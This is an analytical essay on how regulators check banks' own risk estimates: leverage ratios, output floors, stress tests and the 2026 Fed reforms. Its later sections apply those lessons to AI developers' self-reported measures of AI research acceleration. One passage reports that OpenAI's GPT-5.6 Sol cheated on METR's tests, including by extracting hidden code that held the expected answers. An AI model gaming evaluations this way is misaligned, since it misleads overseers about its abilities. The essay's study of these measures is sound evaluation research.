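Some critics argued that the SEC had caused the problem by removing a limit on borrowing. Lee Pickard, a former director of the division that ran the programme, wrote in *American Banker* in August 2008 that the large broker-dealers had lost money because they had too little capital and no limit on their debts. According to the staff's summary of the article, the 2004 rule removed a limit that had barred broker-dealers from owing more than 12 times their net capital, which is roughly the capital they could quickly turn into cash.

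The older rule let a broker-dealer choose between two tests. The first capped its debts at 15 times its net capital, which is the kind of limit Pickard meant. The second required net capital of at least 2% of certain sums, mainly what its customers owed it. A broker-dealer whose customers owed $50 billion needed $1 billion under the second test, however much it had borrowed to buy securities for itself. The staff said the firms in the programme had been using the second test, which had existed since 1975, so the 2004 rule could not have freed them from the 15-times limit. Both tests covered only the broker-dealer, while the figure of 33 to 1 described the whole group.

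The staff were right about this, and the auditors were wrong to imply that Bear Stearns became highly leveraged because the programme had no leverage limit. GAO later reported that four of the five investment banks had a higher ratio of assets to equity in 1998 than in 2006, which also makes the 2004 rule an unlikely main cause. But the rule may still have had some effect. Under the second test, the capital a broker-dealer had to hold against its positions limited its borrowing, and the new rule let the firm's own models set much of that amount. A lower estimate of risk allowed the broker-dealer to hold more securities with the same capital. The size of this effect is hard to judge without knowing how much capital each firm would have had to hold under the old charges.

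The SEC did miss a chance to limit leverage across the whole group. It modelled its programme on the Federal Reserve's supervision of bank holding companies but left out their leverage ratio.

### The same pattern at the large banks

In March 2009 GAO told a Senate subcommittee that examiners had found many weaknesses in risk management at large financial institutions before the crisis, including poor oversight by senior managers and flaws in risk models and stress tests. GAO had reviewed examiners' reports and working papers from 2006 to 2008 on a limited number of these institutions. The examiners had not taken forceful action, such as lowering a firm's rating, until the crisis came. They told GAO that the firms had been in a strong financial position and that managers had presented plans for change.

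In 2006 the Federal Reserve compared stress testing at several large institutions. It found that none had a programme covering all its major financial risks together, and none tested for events that would make it insolvent. GAO found no case in which weaknesses in stress testing had led supervisors to push a firm aggressively to understand its risks better.

The sample was small, and GAO did not compare these firms with others whose supervisors had pressed harder, so the review cannot show how much damage tougher action would have prevented. It is still important evidence about Cox's explanation, because the Federal Reserve and the OCC had the legal powers he said the SEC lacked, and a bank could not simply opt out of supervision. Yet the two agencies' examiners also tended to wait while profits and capital ratios looked healthy.

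## Setting limits that do not rest on the bank's own estimate

A limit that uses none of a firm's own risk estimates applies even if examiners prefer to wait or cannot win an argument with the firm's statisticians. The oldest such limit is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures without risk weights. In 2017 the Basel Committee added the output floor, which stops a bank's own models from cutting its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give.

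### How a crude limit can make banks more honest

Besides serving as a fallback for supervisors who cannot measure risk, a leverage ratio may be necessary to make banks report their risks truthfully. Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, showed this for the case where supervisors often cannot tell which banks are understating their risks, or cannot punish those they catch. With a leverage ratio, the owners have more of their own money at stake, so they gain less from hiding a risk whose losses would fall on others. The bank also has more capital from which to pay a fine.

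Suppose a bank has assets of €100 billion. Its loans are risky enough to need €8 billion of capital, but low risk estimates would let it hold only €1.5 billion. As in the earlier auditing example, each euro of capital costs ten cents more per year than a borrowed euro, and the supervisor catches an understatement in one year out of five.

| € billion | No leverage ratio | Leverage ratio of 3% |
|---|---|---|
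| Capital if the bank understates its risk | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Yearly saving from understating | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Smallest fine that makes honesty worthwhile | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Largest fine the bank could pay | 1.5 | 3.0 |

A leverage ratio reduces what a bank saves by understating its risk, so the bank could pay a fine large enough to deter it. Without the ratio, that fine would exceed all the bank's capital, and understating would be profitable however severe the law was. If the supervisor always imposed the largest fine the bank could pay, it would need to catch 30% of understatements to deter the bank without a leverage ratio, but only 14% with one.

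Blum had published the argument as a Swiss National Bank working paper in January 2007, and Switzerland soon became an example of the problem. It required its banks to hold 20% more capital than the Basel II minimum. According to Swissinfo, the central bank's vice-chairman, Philipp Hildebrand, said in a speech that UBS and Credit Suisse had been among the best-capitalised large international banks in the world on risk-based measures. Yet the Swiss Federal Banking Commission (SFBC, 2008) admitted that the 20% buffer, and a further increase in August 2007, had proved inadequate. Adding a percentage to a capital requirement does little if the requirement is close to zero, and UBS had assigned a VaR of zero to many of the mortgage positions behind its losses. Switzerland then imposed a leverage ratio on both banks. Hildebrand thought that such a limit would not have prevented the crisis but could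 have made it milder.

Colliard disputes Blum's conclusion because it comes from a model with only two kinds of bank and two sizes of loss. With a full range of losses, he still prefers requirements that respond less to reported risk, but he thinks a leverage ratio could backfire. The ratio makes the safest banks lend less, which raises interest rates and gives riskier banks more to gain from understating their risks so they can lend more. Wu and Zhao, in *Optimal Leverage Ratio and Capital Requirements with Limited Regulatory Power*, agree with Blum and conclude that the best long-run rule adds a leverage ratio to the risk-weighted requirement. Colliard's result depends partly on his assumption that each bank has a fixed amount of capital, so a bank that hits the ratio has to lend less. The harm is smaller if safe banks can raise some capital instead.

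### Which requirement binds

Under Basel III, which the Committee agreed in 2010 and completed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models must meet the highest of three requirements. The table compares them for core capital at banks with assets of €100 billion, each holding €10 billion of government bonds. The two risk-weighted requirements are 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, which is a 6% minimum plus the 2.5% buffer a bank needs to pay dividends freely. The leverage ratio requirement is 3%.

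Banks' own estimates gave mortgages a median risk weight of 16% in the American trial of 2004, while the standardised approach gives 30%. For loans to companies without an outside rating, the standardised weight is 100%, while the weight based on banks' own estimates is 82% if the probability of default is 1% and 62% if it is 0.5%. The last two weights are lower than the figures given earlier because Basel III cut the standard loss given default for such loans from 45% to 40%.

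| Bank | Own estimates | Output floor | Leverage ratio | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lender (€80 billion of mortgages, €10 billion to companies at a PD of 1%) | €1.79 billion | €2.10 billion | €3.00 billion | Leverage ratio |
| Company lender (€20 billion of mortgages, €70 billion to companies at a PD of 1%) | €5.15 billion | €4.68 billion | €3.00 billion | Own estimates |
| The same company lender, reporting a PD of 0.5% | €3.95 billion | €4.68 billion | €3.00 billion | Output floor |

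If only its own estimates counted, the company lender would save €1.20 billion by halving its PD estimate from 1% to 0.5%. The floor cuts that saving to €0.47 billion. The bank keeps the full saving from lowering its estimate to about 0.77%. Lowering it further saves nothing more. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its PD, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

The mortgage lender gains nothing by understating its risk, because it needs €3 billion whatever it reports. But it can take more risk without needing more capital. Its risk-weighted assets, after applying the floor, could rise from about €25 billion to €35 billion before the requirement increased. This was the main objection that bankers and some regulators made to the leverage ratio. Sweden's regulator warned that a high ratio could leave the country with a smaller but riskier banking system.

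Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, used data on EU banks from 2005 to 2014 to test the objection that a leverage ratio encourages banks to take more risk. The Basel Committee announced its plan for a leverage ratio at the end of 2009, so they compared banks whose ratio was below 3% with banks above it. The low-ratio banks' risk-weighted assets rose by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets more than they otherwise would have. The researchers then estimated how capital and risk each affected a bank's chance of distress, and simulated minimum ratios of 3%, 4% and 5%. Each minimum made distress less likely, even when they tripled the extra risk-taking.

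This suggests that the objection is right about the direction but exaggerates the size. However, the study measures risk by risk-weighted assets and assumes that banks report their risks truthfully. If banks under pressure also lowered their estimates, they took on more risk than the study found.

### Simple and risk-weighted ratios in the crisis

About 100 banks had assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006, and 37 of them later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the leverage ratios of those 37 averaged 1.2 percentage points below the survivors', a statistically significant difference, while the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. The market value of a bank's shares divided by its total assets explained about ten times as much of the variation in which banks failed as the risk-weighted ratio did.

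Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Ouarda Merrouche studied share prices instead of bank failures. They found that shares in better-capitalised banks did better during the crisis, especially among large banks, and that the link was stronger when they measured capital by the leverage ratio.

Among small American banks, by contrast, risk-weighted ratios predicted failure better than leverage ratios did, in a sample of about 8,500 insured banks of which 442 failed between 2007 and 2012. This may be because small banks make simple loans, which fixed weights describe fairly well. Or it may be because these banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, so those that wanted more risk chose riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect. If the second explanation is right, the leverage ratio may predict failures less well once every bank has to meet it than it did among large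 banks, many of which had no such limit in 2006.

These results are weaker evidence against banks' own models than they appear, because the risk-weighted ratios of 2006 were still calculated mostly with the flat weights set in 1988.

### Failures without internal models

Fixed risk weights could encourage risk-taking as much as banks' own models could. From 2002, US rules gave top-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%, compared with 50% for ordinary mortgages. A bank that held $100 million of ordinary mortgages needed $4 million of capital. If it bundled them into securities, sold the riskiest $10 million and kept the other $90 million with AAA ratings, it needed only $1.44 million.

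That calculation used none of the bank's own estimates. The rule relied on rating agencies, which were paid by the firms that sold the securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

The American leverage ratio limited this manoeuvre. At 4%, the bank needed $3.6 million of capital against the securities it kept. But as Acosta Smith and colleagues note, the ratio covered only items on the balance sheet. Large banks put many such securities into separate companies that they had promised to support, and so avoided both requirements until they had to provide that support.

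Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank in the United States, and IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, are harder to fit with the argument against relying on banks' own models. The OTS supervised both and applied flat risk weights and a leverage ratio to them. At the end of 2007, almost half of the home loans on Washington Mutual's books let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. Many paid less than the interest, so their debts grew.

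Although a leverage ratio does not depend on a bank's estimates of risk, it does depend on what the bank says its loans are worth. Washington Mutual raised about $7 billion from investors in April 2008 and still met the official standard for a "well-capitalised" bank when the OTS closed it on 25 September. Depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in the preceding ten days. JP Morgan Chase bought the bank for $1.9 billion and marked down its loans by about $31 billion, more than the $26 billion of equity that Washington Mutual had reported at the end of June.

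IndyMac's ratio was unreliable for a different reason. In May 2008 the OTS let the bank count $18 million it had just received from its parent as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept its reported capital above the "well-capitalised" line. IndyMac failed that July, which cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general disclosed the backdating in December.

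The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years. The agency depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid up to 15% of them. The examiners would probably not have done better with a different capital formula, because they would not force the bank to act on the deficiencies they had already found.

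Lenders also failed under limits that did not rely on their own models, because flat risk weights, outside ratings and a leverage ratio each let a bank take more risk without holding more capital. The best argument for combining these limits is that a bank can exploit the gaps in one only until it reaches another.

### Adding a bad year to every VaR

In July 2009 the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a stressed VaR, which applies price changes from a year of severe stress, such as 2007–08, to the bank's current positions. The bank adds the capital requirement based on stressed VaR to the one based on ordinary VaR. The bank in the earlier example, with €1 billion of shares, needed €110 million on data from a calm year and €331 million on data from a turbulent one. Under the new rule it needs €441 million. It can still lower the ordinary part by choosing calm data, but it cannot lower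 the €331 million that way.

The Committee expected its changes to the trading rules as a whole to raise large banks' requirements for trading positions three- to fourfold. But stressed VaR still comes from the bank's own model. If the model leaves a risk out, as UBS's did, using prices from a terrible year will not make it count that risk.

A reform the Committee completed in 2019 replaces both figures with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The contract described earlier, with a 0.7% chance of losing €100 million, has a VaR of zero but an expected shortfall of €28 million. The reform also lets a supervisor move a single trading desk to a fixed method if its model performs badly.

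### Supervisors make their own estimates

By February 2009 many investors doubted that the largest American banks were solvent, despite the capital ratios they published. The Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies therefore tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two thirds of the industry's assets. Supervisors wrote two scenarios for the economy in 2009 and 2010, and each bank estimated its losses under both. Supervisors then compared each bank's estimates with loss rates they had calculated themselves and with other banks' figures, and adjusted the estimates that looked too low.

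In the worse scenario, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. The supervisors concluded that the 19 banks could then lose about $600 billion over the two years, and that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. They published each bank's result and gave the ten six months to raise the money. The Treasury was ready to supply what investors would not, but nine of the ten did not need its money.

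A European stress test shows the risk of relying more on banks' own models. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority tested 90 banks, which used their own models under common instructions. Eight banks failed, with a total shortfall of only €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably, with a core capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, but three months later governments had to break it up.

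The result also had causes other than the banks' models. The scenario included only mild losses on government bonds that banks meant to keep, and the test did not cover whether a bank could renew its borrowing, which was Dexia's immediate problem. The American test also had public money behind it, so supervisors could announce a large shortfall without starting a panic.

The Federal Reserve went on to run tests every year, applying its own models to detailed loan data from the banks. Since 2020 the results have determined part of each large bank's capital requirement. But a supervisor's model covers only the dangers in its scenarios. The 2022 scenario assumed that interest rates would stay close to zero. Rates rose steeply instead, and Silicon Valley Bank, which had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, failed in March 2023. The bank had grown so fast that its first test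 was not due until 2024.

### Europe re-examines the models

When the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, it inherited models that national authorities had approved. Its inspectors re-examined them between 2017 and 2019, carrying out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recording more than 5,000 shortcomings. Many of the serious shortcomings in loan models concerned how banks calculated the probability of default and loss given default, the two estimates that most affect the capital requirement.

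The ECB let the banks keep using their models, but told them to fix the faults and imposed higher requirements on many in the meantime. Risk-weighted assets covered by the models rose by about 12%, or €275 billion. At the 8% minimum, banks had to hold about €22 billion more capital against them.

The ECB's 12% is far below the 76% that Behn and colleagues' calculation implies for German company loans. But the ECB's figure covers later years and more kinds of lending, and it comes from correcting faults in method and data, not from replacing banks' estimates with actual defaults. A model can pass a review of its method and still give estimates that are too low, so the ECB's figure is better read as a lower bound on the understatement.

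In 2017 the Basel Committee also let banks make fewer of their own estimates. It barred them from using their own LGDs for loans to large companies and other banks, and raised the lowest PD they could use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. This is close to Colliard's advice to make requirements less sensitive to what banks report.

### Unfinished rules and the secrecy of the stress test

Countries have adopted the 2017 package at different speeds. The European Union has applied most of it since January 2025, and its output floor is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain set its start date for January 2027. Both delayed parts of the trading-book rules, partly so that their banks would not face tougher requirements than American banks. The EU moved those rules to 2026 and then to 2027, while Britain chose 2028 for the part that lets banks use their own models.

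In 2023, American agencies proposed to stop large banks from using their own models to set capital requirements for loans. The banks campaigned against the plan, which would have raised their requirements considerably. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued three new proposals that rescinded it, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Large American banks already have a stricter floor than the international one, because the Collins amendment, a 2010 law, bars them from using their models to go below the full standardised requirement. But in November 2025 the agencies relaxed the extra leverage ratio for the largest banks because they thought it was discouraging those banks from trading safe government bonds.

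In a separate dispute over the stress test, banks objected that the Federal Reserve set their capital requirements with models they could not see, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to finalise changes to the test (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes would make the test more transparent and publicly accountable, and the resulting capital requirements less volatile.

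TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, gives the details. The Federal Reserve will ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results. If a bank's test losses rise from 3% to 5% of its risk-weighted assets and stay there, its requirement will rise by one percentage point in the first year and another in the second.

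Public comment can expose errors in the supervisors' models, and a bank can fairly ask why it must raise billions. But banks can also learn from a published model which risks it underrates. Suppose the model predicts losses of 5% on two kinds of property loan, and a bank knows from experience that one kind would lose 8%. The riskier loans pay more interest, so the bank moves €20 billion into them from the other kind. It would lose €600 million more in a crisis, but its capital requirement would not change. Greenspan had described banks doing much the same with the flat weights of 1988.

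Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board who opposed the changes, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave the system relying on a test that lacked credibility. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total. That forecast will be wrong if banks use the published models to decide which loans to make.

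## Testing AI developers' own measures of how far AI speeds up their research

The Federal Reserve could check banks' loss estimates against its own models because it had detailed data on their loans, but most of the data on how far AI speeds up AI research stay inside the companies that do the research. In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published several acceleration measures, figures meant to show how far AI systems speed up or carry out the work of producing new AI systems. Governments have good reason to want such measures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster progress could bring destructive capabilities before the defences against them, and that people could lose the ability to oversee the research.

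### What the developers publish

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (R&D), up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale Anthropic took from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI automated each one, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

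Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages. More than 90% of the work reached level 3 or 4, and none reached level 5. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate. As evidence, OpenAI reported that by mid-August the AI agents in its research organisation (programs that carry out tasks with software tools) ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. It also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and found that success rates had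 generally risen between January and July. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. In the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic compares its research speed-up with a threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace.

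| Measure | Who defined it | Who scores it | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that Claude "leads" | Epoch AI wrote the scale, Anthropic chose how to apply it | Anthropic, using its own models | Percentages, not the work records |
| "Automated research intern" | OpenAI | OpenAI, partly with an AI classifier | Charts and a short account of the methods |
| Share of code written by AI | Each company | Each company | A single percentage |
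| Twofold speed-up | Anthropic | Anthropic | An estimate, or a statement that the speed-up is below two |

### The same work, scored two ways

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Raters can disagree about a task, and the result also depends on how they add up the tasks.

| Kind of task | Number | Hours each would take a person | Total hours | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing experiment code | 30 | 1 | 30 | Leads |
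| Watching training runs | 30 | 2 | 60 | Leads |
| Analysing results | 25 | 6 | 150 | Collaborates |
| Designing experiments | 10 | 16 | 160 | Collaborates |
| Choosing which ideas to pursue | 5 | 40 | 200 | Assists |

AI leads 60% of the tasks but only 15% of the hours. If another rater decides that the researchers were supervising the AI on the analysis work rather than directing it closely, AI's share rises to 85% of the tasks and 40% of the hours. The team could therefore truthfully report a share as low as 15% or as high as 85%.

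The share of tasks that AI leads also depends on how the team divides its work into tasks. If the team counts each code fix as two tasks, finding the fault and repairing it, AI leads 69% of the tasks instead of 60%. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by splitting a task only where its parts might become automated at very different times, but deciding where to split still takes judgement. It also warned that new tasks could appear and that old ones could disappear. For example, AI systems may not need to write each other memos.

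Anthropic found that setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of its interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* An index with a fixed list of tasks would leave out this new work and overstate how much people had handed over to AI.

OpenAI's success rates depend on a similar choice, because OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents succeed at 60 tasks out of 100, fail at 20, and the outcome of the other 20 is unclear, the reported success rate is 75%. If people had to help with more than half of the successes, agents completed fewer than 30 of the 100 tasks on their own. Both figures are correct, but the second is needed to judge how close agents are to working alone.

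### From a share of the work to a speed-up

A regulator cannot work out how much faster the research goes just from the fact that Claude leads 26% of it. Suppose the 26% now takes people no time at all and the least automated 10% takes as long as before. If working with AI makes people 1.2 times as fast at the remaining 64%, the whole job goes about 1.6 times as fast, and if it makes them twice as fast, the whole job goes about 2.4 times as fast. The index would be the same in both cases, but only the second speed-up would exceed Anthropic's threshold.

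The share of code written by AI is even less informative. Amdahl's law describes how the slowest step limits a process when the other steps speed up. If researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, 10% reviewing it and 60% on everything else, and AI cuts the writing time by 80%, the work goes 1.3 times as fast. But if the extra code doubles the time they spend reviewing, the work goes less than 1.2 times as fast. Human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

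OpenAI made the same point about its own figures. The tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and the supply of computing power may also limit research. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so some of the increase may not be due to AI agents.

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls and interviews at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, people who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The same investigation found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right if staff had become 12 times as fast at about half of the work that limits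 progress and no faster at the rest. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity gains.

### What would count as an exception

A bank's value-at-risk is a prediction that can be checked against the next day's trading results. A developer's estimate of how far AI speeds up its research can be tested in a similar way only if the developer announces the estimate in advance, along with the scores its future models should reach.

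Suppose an index of AI capability used to rise by 10 points a year, and a developer says its models are now improving 1.5 times as fast. They should then gain 7.5 points in the next six months, or 10 if the true speed-up is twofold. Suppose also that measured gains are typically off by 2 points. A regulator that accepted the same 10.8% rate of false alarms as the 1996 bank backtest would record an exception when the gain exceeded about 10 points, and would catch the understatement only about half the time. After a full year, the expected gains are 15 and 20 points, and the chance of catching it rises to about 90%. But a year is a long time to wait, given that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

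The closest thing to such a test came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying benchmark scores, computing power and other internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

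METR's estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it had. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report on where the company stood against its own safety policy.

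The estimate also depends on the years METR used for comparison. If the index rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 now, the speed-up is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and a normal year would have brought 13 points, the speed-up is about 1.5. METR raised the possibility of an unusually slow earlier period, as Diario Popular reported in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

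A rise in the index would not show that AI caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research behind it.

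Outside forecasts have already produced something like an exception. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) His whole range lies below METR's confidence interval, though the top of his range would not have surprised METR. The comparison is fair only if his forecast and METR's estimate refer to the same quantity.

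Outsiders could not have made this comparison from public models. Mowshowitz points out that without Anthropic's unreleased models, the data could be read as one jump in capability and an otherwise unchanged trend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

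A regulator also needs to know whether the speed-up will grow, since better models could speed up the research that produces still better ones. A steady speed-up of 1.9 would bring 3.8 years of progress at the old pace in two years. If the speed-up doubled in the second year, the total would be 5.7 years. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck large enough to stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. A regulator can't tell the two paths apart from one year of scores, because they are the same until the second year.

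### What happened when outsiders ran the tests

METR has tried to measure AI's effect on programmers directly, in trials that randomly assign whether a programmer may use AI for each task. In early 2025, AI made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower. In February, METR (2026) reported a later trial in which returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

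METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. If a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, AI would save a quarter of the total time. But the trial would show no saving if the programmer kept those five tasks out of it.

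METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of speedup. If a programmer needs an hour for each of four tasks, and four agents working at the same time need two hours for each, every task takes twice as long but all four are done in half the time. METR now considers the method unreliable. Both problems got worse as AI became more useful, so the trial became less accurate when its results mattered most.

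Cheating has complicated tests of the models themselves. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

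| How METR scored attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can reliably measure |

None of these ways of treating cheating is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The highest estimate for the same model and set of tasks is about 24 times the lowest.

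METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. Those scores may well be right, but they were not an independent check. METR was relying on the developer's own numbers, much as the examiners at AIG had relied on departments inside the firm.

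Staff surveys are no better as a fallback. By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its models had passed nearly all of the company's own tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess whether the models could automate research. If one employee in ten thought that a model had crossed an important line, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them almost one time in five. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its framing and size. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research well before it could do all the work itself.

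### Why the developers' figures cannot yet be compared

Supervisors could compare two banks' estimates because both described the same borrower. Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, even when they use similar words. In August, Anthropic's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them, while OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 times as long as its researchers worked. Anthropic's figure covers only agents that an employee is directing, and compares their hours with that employee's. OpenAI compares all the agent use it can track with all the labour in its research organisation, including managers.

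A measure of agent hours depends on which hours the developer counts. Anthropic's figure of six agent hours for each human hour includes only computing and tool use, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If Anthropic had counted whole sessions, the figure would have been roughly 30 agent hours for each human hour.

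Anthropic and OpenAI both used Epoch AI's work in September, but Anthropic rated its research on the 0-to-5 scale, while OpenAI sorted its agents' text into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Google's figure of 50%, which Chan and colleagues cite, is also hard to compare with Anthropic's 80%, because Google's is for new code and Anthropic's is for merged code, and developers discard some code before merging the rest.

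Anthropic's and Epoch AI's capability indices share a name and a statistical method, but Anthropic's uses mostly internal benchmarks. Few models have taken both sets of tests, so the two scores do not share a reliable scale, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to tasks that agents carry out, while progress in mathematics drives the top scores on Epoch AI's. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

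Researchers have not agreed on a unit either. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, proposes ranking AI systems by how much they accelerate the labour that goes into AI research. That is closer to what Anthropic's staff estimated at 12 than to METR's figure of 1.9, which measures how fast the models improve. If a law referred only to a "twofold speed-up", Anthropic could therefore exceed that threshold several times over or fall short of it, depending on the measure used.

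Anthropic has asked other developers to publish similar measurements, Yeni Şafak reported in *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. More figures would help little if each company chose its own method. A common test, like the test portfolios that supervisors sent to banks, would need:

- the same tasks for every developer, kept secret beforehand, with planning and analysis as well as coding;
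- the same supporting software, time limit and computing budget, because all three affect the scores;
- one rule for scoring attempts to cheat;
- each developer's best internal model as well as the ones it has released;
- enough very difficult tasks that the best models do not pass them all.

Such a test would show which models were better at research tasks, but not which company's research had sped up more. Two developers with equally good models could progress at different speeds because one had more computing power for experiments. Two developers that report different speed-ups can therefore both be right, unlike two banks that disagreed about the same borrower.

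There are also too few leading AI developers to use the statistical methods that exposed the banks. Behn and colleagues had 45 banks and hundreds of thousands of loan observations, enough to tell a pattern from bad luck. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but an average can hide one firm's unusually large speed-up. If three developers report speed-ups of 1.1, 1.1 and 2.3, the average is 1.5, the same as if all three had reported 1.5.

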